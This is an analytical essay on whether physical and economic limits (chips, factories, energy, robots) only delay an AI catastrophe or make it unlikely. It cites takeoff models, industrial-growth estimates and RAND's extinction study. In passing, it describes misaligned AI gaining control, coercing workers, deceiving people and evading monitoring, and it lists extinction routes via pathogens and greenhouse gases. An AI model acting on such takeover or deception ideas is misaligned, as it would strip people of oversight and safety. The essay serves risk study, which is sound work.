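# Do material constraints slow an AI catastrophe or prevent it?

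## The two claims and the step between them

Many researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They usually argue that if AI systems far outperform people at planning, research and persuasion, and their aims differ from what people want, the systems could end up in charge. Critics often answer that intelligence alone can't change the physical world. To run the world or kill everyone in it, they say, an AI system would need factories, robots, chips and electricity, which take years to build.

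*Material constraints* are physical or economic limits on what AI systems can do or how fast they can do it, including their dependence on human labour. People draw two conclusions from them. The *delay claim* is that material constraints lengthen both the period in which AI becomes far more capable than people and the time AI systems would need to gain control. The *low-risk claim* is that material constraints make a catastrophe unlikely. Evidence for the delay claim supports the low-risk claim only if the step from one to the other is sound, and people often leave that step unstated.

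### Alignment, takeover and catastrophe

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour reliably match what its developers and the public intend. Developers train a system on examples and feedback rather than specifying its aims directly, and the training can instil aims they did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and headed for the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. Missing a coin is harmless, but the same sort of error could do harm in a system that can act on a large scale. The survey describes alignment as an open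 scientific problem.

A *takeover* is AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. The survey's broader term, *loss of control*, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that the "impossible" cases last indefinitely but need not end in extinction. They range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, and *takeover* does not cover that case.

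Extinction and permanent loss of control have different material requirements. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as AI systems together with all the chips, power plants, mines and robots they would need to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. AI systems would have to reach that point before killing everyone, because otherwise they would not survive either. But Cotra finds it plausible that they could take over and keep robust control before then, while people still did key physical tasks. So evidence that machines cannot maintain a power grid on their own bears directly on extinction and much less on takeover.

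### How long a slow takeoff lasts

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length matters because it affects which responses are feasible. Bostrom also offered a simple formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, sets out:

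rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to climb once AI reached human level, first because the field would attract much more money and interest, and later because the AI would do most of the work. He thought recalcitrance would probably hold steady or drop. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though a slow one remained possible. Material constraints enter this formula as higher recalcitrance. The writer Kevin Kelly raised a similar objection, arguing that speeding up thought will not speed up progress very much because progress soon has to wait for slower processes.

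Later writers use "slow" for much shorter periods. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count years as slow and months as fast, so a three-year takeoff is slow on their scale and moderate on Bostrom's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an economic definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI risk, assumes that progress at full speed would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If material constraints tripled that time to four and a half years, the takeoff would still be moderate in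 Bostrom's sense.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. Even in the view Cotra labels slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. Cotra also suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but a very long wait before it transforms the physical world. If so, much of their confidence depends on the delay claim.

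### Where the argument has a gap

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a version of the argument in May 2023 in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI. Lee granted that AI systems might improve their own code until they surpassed people, but argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue system would start without any of them. Lee compared this to the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that such a weapon was possible, but building one took a six-year project with tens of thousands of workers, and President Truman decided how to use it. Lee concluded that an AI takeover would likewise be "a gradual, multi-decade process" and that people would have "plenty of time to change course".

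Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. To gain control, an AI system needs physical means, such as robots, factories, energy and people to run them.
2. It can acquire those means only slowly.
3. So a takeover would take years or decades (the delay claim).
4. So a takeover is unlikely (the low-risk claim).

Steps 1 and 2 support step 3, but step 4 does not follow. Let *T* be the time a takeover takes to complete, with *T* infinite if no takeover ever completes. The delay claim is about how large *T* is when it is finite, while the low-risk claim is about the probability that *T* is infinite. If every finite value of *T* were ten times larger, takeovers would take much longer, but the probability that one eventually completes would not change.

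Delay lowers the probability that a takeover is completed within a fixed period, such as the next five years, because some takeovers that would have finished inside the period now finish after it. Someone who argues from delay that a takeover is unlikely soon therefore has a valid argument, but concluding that one is unlikely ever to happen requires a further premise.

Lee outlines one, urging militaries and companies to keep people in charge of the physical world, for instance by disconnecting power plants from the internet and rolling out humanoid robots and military drones carefully. But this is advice, and the low-risk claim also requires a forecast that people will follow it.

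Missing premises are common in this debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down Lex Fridman Podcast guests' statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises. For 76 percent of the 1,943 conclusions, the supporting argument left at least one premise unstated. (The models inferred the missing premises by assuming that the speakers meant their reasoning to be coherent.) One argument in their catalogue, which two speakers made, is close to Lee's. It is that advanced AI needs specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, physical limits prevent it from spreading quickly, and so society has time to observe, debate and respond. This leaves open whether society will use that time to respond.

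The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. Scarce chips and clumsy robots restrict capabilities and opportunity, but they don't change a misaligned system's harmful propensity.

### Three premises that could close it

For a misaligned system to complete a takeover, it must be physically possible for the system to get that far, nobody may halt the process first, and the system must still be misaligned when it arrives. As a product of probabilities:

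P(takeover) = P(within reach) × P(nobody halts it, given that) × P(still misaligned, given both)

Slowness lowers the product only by lowering one of these factors, and each factor has its own connecting premise.

The constraint might be a permanent ceiling that keeps AI systems below the level at which they could take control. A podcast guest in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue argued that a runaway AI would have to commandeer vast planetary resources, and that Earth does not have enough energy and materials for that. Growth on a finite planet certainly stops somewhere, but the argument requires it to stop before AI systems could take over, which is much harder to show. Cotra pictures a self-sufficient AI population growing by orders of magnitude before it meets physical limits, and a takeover might require only a small part of the planet's resources.

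Alternatively, people stop the slow process on the way. This requires somebody to notice it, have the means to halt it, and act while people can still change the outcome. Slowness helps, since nobody can organise a response to a takeover that lasts an afternoon, but a slow process can still run to its end while people watch or argue. Other parts of the process may also be fast even if the physical part is slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a case where capabilities grow rapidly inside laboratories but spread slowly outside them, so that outsiders see little until companies decide to deploy.

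Finally, people may use the time to remove the danger by solving alignment before any system can take control. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, this was why Bostrom thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe. The post proposes measuring takeoff speed by how much alignment work humanity can do between human-level and superintelligent AI, rather than by clock time. If new tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, people could do a great deal of alignment work even in a short takeoff. Ten years in which hardly anyone worked on the problem would count as a fast takeoff. One commenter objected that nobody knows how much work successful alignment requires, so the measure has no threshold. This is a real difficulty, and it applies equally to anyone who says that a decade is enough.

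Much of the disagreement is about these premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts who consider loss of control implausible argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades and count on institutions to adapt as it does. Koçak and colleagues compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, and found that both treat extinction as unacceptable. The two disagree largely about whether AI capabilities will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a failure.

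### Rate limits, ceilings and dependence

A material constraint can support different premises depending on what it does. A *rate limit* slows a process without changing where it ends up. A *ceiling* stops a process from ever passing a certain level. *Dependence* means that AI systems cannot keep going without people. Such systems could not kill everyone and survive, but they could still control people, just as a dairy farmer needs the herd to stay in business but still runs the farm.

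A limit on how fast AI capability grows delays the point at which it reaches a given level, but doesn't prevent it from getting there. Another guest in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue argued that science consumes exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly, and that self-improving AI would meet the same friction. Suppose that is right, and capability grows as *a* × *t*, where *t* is time and *a* is a constant. Capability then reaches any threshold *K* at time *K*/*a*, so halving *a* doubles the wait. Capability stays below *K* permanently only if it levels off before reaching it. That could happen if the exponentially growing supply of resources ran out first, but anyone making this argument would have to show that it will run out, and slow growth is not evidence of that.

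AI's dependence on people is harder to classify, because it can end. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI systems could sustain themselves without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance in the next 20, because robots have to become cheap, durable and easy to repair, and factories and regulatory approval take time. Lee also gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. So even by Lee's estimates, dependence is probably temporary, in which case it would delay extinction caused by AI but not rule it out.

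While AI systems depend on human labor, people have leverage because they can refuse to work. How much leverage depends on how many people the systems need. Cotra guesses, and Lee agrees, that tens of millions of people now keep the AI population running. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. Lee doubts that it could fall so far while robots still leave the last 1 percent of many jobs undone, because some of that work must be done on site, at a mine in Chile for example. Lee accepts that an AI system could in theory run a whole society a decade or longer before robots could replace people, by instructing them through cameras and earpieces, but doubts that people would put up with it. That doubt is a prediction about human resistance, so it belongs with the premise that people stop the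 process on the way.

### One year or ten

Suppose two worlds contain the same misaligned AI system. In one, robots and factories are plentiful, and the system gains permanent control after a year. In the other, everything physical is scarce and slow, so it takes ten years to do so. People in the slower world get nine more years of running their own affairs, which is worth a great deal to them, but they then lose control as completely as people in the faster one.

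The slower world ends well only if something happens in those nine years that did not happen in the faster one. Robot production might level off permanently at a number too small to matter. Grid operators might notice in year four that nobody can account for a growing share of the electricity, and governments might then shut the system down while they still can. Or researchers might work out by year seven how to align such a system, and developers might replace the existing one. Scarcity gives people more time for the last two but does not cause either. Someone who defends the low-risk claim has to say which of these events to expect and why.

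A critic could fairly object that the example is unrealistic, because no real system would stay the same for ten years. Developers would release new versions, learning from failures and fixing them, and LeCun's optimism rests partly on this kind of gradual, iterative development. But this objection adds repairs to the example, and those repairs have to succeed, whereas some only hide the fault. Evaluators have begun to test for behaviour that evades oversight, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalising such behaviour can produce models whose outputs evade the monitoring instead. After a decade of corrections like these, the slower world would have a system that passes its tests but is still misaligned.

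## How far material limits slow AI research and industry

Material constraints slow both AI research and industry. Research needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments, while industry needs mines, power plants, factories and machines to work in them. Delays are longer in industry. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but building a single new factory usually takes a year or two.

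### Chips, experiments and AI that improves AI

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If better systems do more of that work, progress could feed on itself and produce an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capabilities. But researchers, human or not, need computers to test their ideas on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

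rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten while the supply of chips stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5-fold. Multiplying the labour by a hundred speeds progress up less than 13-fold. Most of the extra labour is wasted, but adding more always helps a little.

In a stricter model, adding labour soon brings little gain. Suppose progress runs at speed 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*), where *L* is labour, *C* is computing power and both start at 1. With *C* fixed, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the speed, a hundred times gives 1.98, and no amount of labour doubles it. This limits the speed of research but not what it eventually achieves. With a hundred times the labour, twenty years' worth of progress at the original speed would still arrive in a little over ten.

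Experiments also take time, however clever the experimenter. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, writes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate the largest training runs take three to four months. A developer who has to see the result of one such run before designing the next can do only three or four a year. Smaller experiments can run side by side, so this limit matters most if the important discoveries need large runs. Davidson (2026) raises the possibility in *Updates from METR report* that the benefits of some algorithms may appear only at a new scale, in which case research has to wait for bigger data centres.

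Davidson, who studies AI growth at the research organisation Forethought, breaks the feedback loop into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A shortage of chips weakens the middle stage, but whether progress still speeds up over time with the chips held fixed depends on the strength of the whole loop. Suppose capability, on some measure, first doubles in a year. If every later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. A weaker loop, in which every later doubling takes 20 percent more time, reaches the same capability in about 26 years.

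The supply of chips is growing fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. By its count, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a company's research computing grew 2.5-fold a year, Greenblatt's formula implies that chips alone would make its progress about 1.5 times as fast each year. If its computing stopped growing, AI would have to roughly double the research labour every year to compensate.

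Shortages of electricity or money could slow AI research and industry. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can borrow to keep building after that, but only if lenders continue to expect good returns.

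### The pace of AI research in 2026

The best evidence on whether chips are holding research back comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR unusually deep access. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

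Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Davidson thinks that a doubling of research speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strict bottlenecks some economists have proposed. The formula that caps research at double speed implies such a bottleneck. Davidson still thinks bottlenecks could appear somewhat later, and has always considered those the most plausible. The inference depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI labour. METR attributed 80 percent of it to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. If AI accounts for half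 of a doubling in multiplicative terms, it alone made research about 1.4 times as fast, which is compatible with the strict formula.

The doubling could also be a one-off gain from reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through problems at length. These models arrived in 2024, and OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a scale that merges many benchmarks) roughly doubled in speed around then. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress made a similar jump only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain later. Nobody has yet seen a second doubling at either company.

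OpenAI's records show a sharper break. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

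gw thinks a backlog explains most of this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of accumulated research reached a single model at around the time of the break. A company can clear a backlog only once. Loss is also a partial measure, since it leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, observes. And broader measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, show no matching break. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

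The forecast of ever faster research is uncertain, but there is little sign that a shortage of chips is holding research to its old pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes an 18-month takeoff. If scarce chips halved its speed throughout, it would take three years. They would have to cut the speed by four-fifths for it to take seven and a half years.

### How fast factories could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that production of physical goods should take off later and more slowly than AI research. Building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system, and even with a perfect robot design, manufacturing millions of robots would take years. But production could grow rapidly once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves, a process called an *industrial explosion*.

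Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast that growth could be in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of reports. Binder assumes that AI systems and robots can do all human work, but that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods, with no new science or better machinery.

The answer comes from *input-output tables*, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes ore, electricity and machining. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest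 detailed American tables describe 2017, and Binder's main calculation uses 398 sectors.

An economy can use a year's output to supply the production process itself, to replace worn-out equipment, to add new equipment, or to feed, house and entertain people. Growth is fastest when nothing goes to people. Let *x* be the list of outputs by industry. For each dollar of output, let *A* be the goods an industry uses up, *D* the equipment it has to replace and *B* the stock of equipment and buildings it needs. If every industry grows at the same rate *g* and consumption is zero, then

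*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The *von Neumann growth rate* is the largest *g* for which some mix of outputs satisfies this equation. The mix matters because a surplus of office furniture can't make up for a shortage of machine tools. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction rises from about 5 percent to nearly 20 percent.

In an imaginary economy that makes only machines, $100 of machines produces $150 of machines a year. Production uses up $60 of that, and another $11 replaces worn-out machines, leaving $79 of new machines, which are put to work immediately. The stock grows at a rate of 0.79 a year, so with continuous compounding it doubles in ln 2/0.79 years, or about 10.5 months. If people consume half of the surplus, the growth rate falls to 0.395 and the stock doubles every 21 months, as does the amount people consume.

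Binder's estimate for the real American economy is also 0.79 per year if plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. At today's working hours it is 0.56 per year, which means doubling in about 15 months.

The present economy grows much more slowly because it cannot manufacture workers. A new factory is useless without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Robots would remove that limit at a modest cost. If a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour day and night, it pays for itself in six weeks. Adding robots and computers to the calculation lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79.

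The computing cost is the least certain number here because it depends on how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude. Binder tested a case in which robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times the computing power. The growth rate dropped to 0.46, with a doubling time of about 18 months. The true computing requirement could be even higher than in that case.

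### What each constraint subtracts

Binder then makes various assumptions that are less favorable to the economy. All the rates below assume round-the-clock operation and include the cost of robots and computers.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No further constraints | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Poorer metal and mineral ores | about 0.77 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
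| All electricity from nuclear plants, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All electricity from solar with four-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Buildings wait six months to enter service, equipment about one | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Buildings wait two years, equipment six months | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Doubled mining and fossil-fuel costs, plus the shorter waits | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming a large share of output | 0.32 | 26 months |

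Metals limit growth only a little. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of copper goods means mining as much again from worse deposits. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would then take 1.4 times as much capital as it does today, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size. But mining is a small part of total capital, and the fastest-growing economy would consist largely of steel, for which good ore is plentiful.

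Oil is different because it does run out. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold expansion at least 2,500 billion. An economy that relied on oil would therefore run out of it before its capital stock grew fivefold. It could burn coal instead, with catastrophic effects on the climate, or electrify. Electrification would slow growth considerably, probably by more than the table suggests, since Binder leaves out transmission and backup power. Even so, doubling would take about two years, and growth would continue.

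Construction delays work in a less obvious way. If buildings and machines take *τ* years to enter service, the ones starting work today date from a time when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gτ*). For the imaginary one-product economy, growth then has to satisfy

*g* = 0.79 × e^(−*gτ*)

A delay of half a year gives *g* = 0.59 and a doubling time of 14 months, close to what Binder finds with all 398 sectors. Each additional delay slows growth by less, because a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting. Delays alone would stretch the doubling time to ten years only if every machine sat idle for 35 years before use. Factories mostly take one to two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

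### Converting today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's has plenty of shops, offices and houses but too few machine-tool makers. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how each industry would change during the conversion if people's living standards stayed at their present level. Energy production is the slowest essential sector to expand, so Binder uses it to track the size of the economy.

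With no construction delays and plants running day and night, energy output doubles 2.4 years after full automation. More realistic delays and savings rates raise that to between four and five years. In one typical case, the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use. The first doubling then takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3 more. In a pessimistic case, with 30 percent invested and a one-year delay, doubling takes 6.7 years and quadrupling takes more than ten.

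Low investment slows growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13 percent of national output into a self-reproducing robot industry, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, output still doubles in about twelve years, because most of the robot industry's investment comes from its own output once it gets going.

These are the fastest paths a perfectly informed planner could find. Real investors would hesitate, bid against each other for the same machine tools and build some of the wrong things. Binder concedes that the start might be slow, but points out that the economy will probably have shifted some way towards automation before AI can do everything. It is hard to know which effect is larger. A reader who thinks the planner is far too optimistic could double these times, which would put the first doubling at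 eight to ten years.

### The dispute over chips

Factories also need chips, both for the robots and for the AI systems that run them. Some people who accept most of Binder's argument think chip production would be the bottleneck. Making leading-edge chips is extremely complex and has long lead times, so spending more may not be enough to double production every year. On this view, an average over the whole economy hides the problem, because one indispensable industry that can only double every three years would soon limit the growth of the others.

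The reply is that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. Data centres make up about half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Because the sector is so small, the economy can make up for long lead times by building far more chip factories than it currently needs and starting on them early. Older kinds of chip, which are easier to make in quantity, could also do some of the computing.

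Epoch AI's figures give this reply some support, since new AI computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year and Binder's economy needs only about a doubling. But part of that growth comes from better chips, and chipmakers can also shift existing production lines to AI. Neither is the same as building new chip factories that fast, so chips could well add years to the early part of an industrial explosion. The sceptics may also be right that the trouble would start only after several doublings. But chips would set a ceiling only if there were some reason production could not keep expanding at all.

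### Growth before robots, and after better ones

Binder starts the clock when machines can do every job and then freezes technology. Davidson and Hadshar do neither, and they describe three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece and get instructions at every step. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. That estimate is generous because the factors overlap. Well-run firms, for example, already employ better workers. But even a threefold gain would matter, because it requires no robots.

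In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first. They base this partly on American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its physical capital every year. That rate suggests a doubling time of two years, which they expect AI management and night shifts to shorten. The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

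The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build almost anything. The doubling time might then fall to days or weeks. The evidence is an analogy with animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but not that anyone could design a machine that does so and also builds power stations.

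Gradual improvement matters more for the next few decades. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first lasts a year, nine doublings take about five years, instead of nine at a constant growth rate. They present their note as rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Still, if the growth rate rises at all, Binder's assumption of frozen technology makes the industrial explosion look slower than it might be.

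### The case for slow growth

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Their best argument starts from the fact that tasks depend on each other, as when a builder with a perfect bricklaying machine still has to wait for the plumber.

The economists Jones and Tonetti found that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Yet they also found that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the same tasks add little, because the slowest-improving tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit overall productivity. Growth therefore depends on how quickly machines take over more tasks.

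The economics podcast Justified Posteriors discussed an extreme version of the argument for material limits, a model co-written by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In the model, output levels off however far AI advances because the physical sector limits it. This conclusion holds as long as AI cannot expand the physical sector, so the podcast's hosts and guest debated whether "non-automatable" would be a better name for that sector. Binder's calculation assumes that AI can expand the physical sector.

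Binder argues that output can still grow a lot if only a few tasks need people. If one task in 20 still needs them, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. In general, if people must still do a share *s* of the work, output can grow to at most 1/*s* times today's level. Timothy B. Lee's hard-to-automate last 1 percent would therefore allow a hundredfold expansion, provided that displaced workers can and will do the remaining jobs, such as repairing pumps at a mine in Chile. If machines can do only half the work, however, output can only double until more of it is automated. So the economists' case is strong if automation stalls halfway, but it weakens as the share of work left to people shrinks.

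Robots have improved quickly, but they are a long way from doing every physical job. In August 2026 Binder described systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models that control robot arms and fly drones. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough and only the intelligence to control it is missing, because people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work such as surgery for decades. Lee would answer that a robot also has to be durable and easy to repair. A laundry-folding demonstration is weak evidence of durability or ease of repair.

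A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely one is. Binder would partly agree. The series says economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but calls this "a claim about technology rather than economics".

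### Years added

Most of these constraints slow an automated economy's growth without capping its size. This is true of ore, electrification, construction delays, chip factories and the conversion of today's industries. Oil would cap the economy's size only if the economy did not switch to something else. The planet must eventually impose a limit, but Davidson and Hadshar calculate that robots could reach doubling times of less than a day before the Earth ran out of room for them.

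Tasks that only people can do are the most credible limit on AI research and industry. How tight the limit is depends on how many such tasks remain, and it lasts only as long as machines haven't learned to do them.

A chip shortage plausibly delays AI research by several months to a few years. In industry, the physical build-out puts roughly four to seven years between full automation and the first doubling of energy production, or perhaps ten if investors are slow and chips are scarce. Later doublings would take one to three years each.

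The wait for full automation could be far longer than any of these delays. Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when AI systems could do without people are decades apart, and much of that gap comes from different expectations about robots. By contrast, adding a one-year delay to every construction project in Binder's model pushes back the first doubling by only about three years.

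## What killing or subduing humanity would physically require

Slow mining, construction and robot production delay an AI catastrophe only if the AI systems need new mines, buildings and robots. How much they need depends on whether the catastrophe is extinction, takeover or an irreversible loss of control.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. They defined extinction as the death of everyone, which excludes a collapse of civilisation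 with survivors. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

They examined three threats: nuclear weapons, pathogens, and *geoengineering*, which here means deliberately heating the planet.

Nuclear weapons ranked as the least likely to kill everyone. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. If an AI system launched them all, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would be cataclysmic, but some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The size of the stockpile sets something close to a hard limit on the damage, though that limit would rise if governments built many more weapons.

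Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing the world's population to 5,000 would require killing about 99.99994 percent. The team thought that deliberate design could bring a disease's lethality close to that level. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach them afterwards. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

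Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would make the Earth uninhabitable, which is less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis. It also describes AI's contribution as unclear. Making that much gas would be a huge industrial project, and whoever ran it would have to hide it from international monitoring throughout.

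The team concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. They opposed halting AI development as a precaution because people would lose its benefits. They recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would add physical obstacles where few exist now.

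This is reassuring only to the extent that the three methods represent all the others. A future system might find a method that the team did not consider, or combine several, which the study describes as the realistic choice for a capable adversary. The finding that extinction could not be accidental also applies only to these three methods. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder models, for example, nothing goes to feeding or housing people. AI systems that ran a fully automated economy this way would starve everyone without aiming to kill them. But they would need an enormous industrial base and would already have to be in control.

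### The four capabilities

According to the RAND team, an AI system would need all four of the following to cause extinction in these scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants (*material*)
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and nobody finds out in time
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers (*material*)

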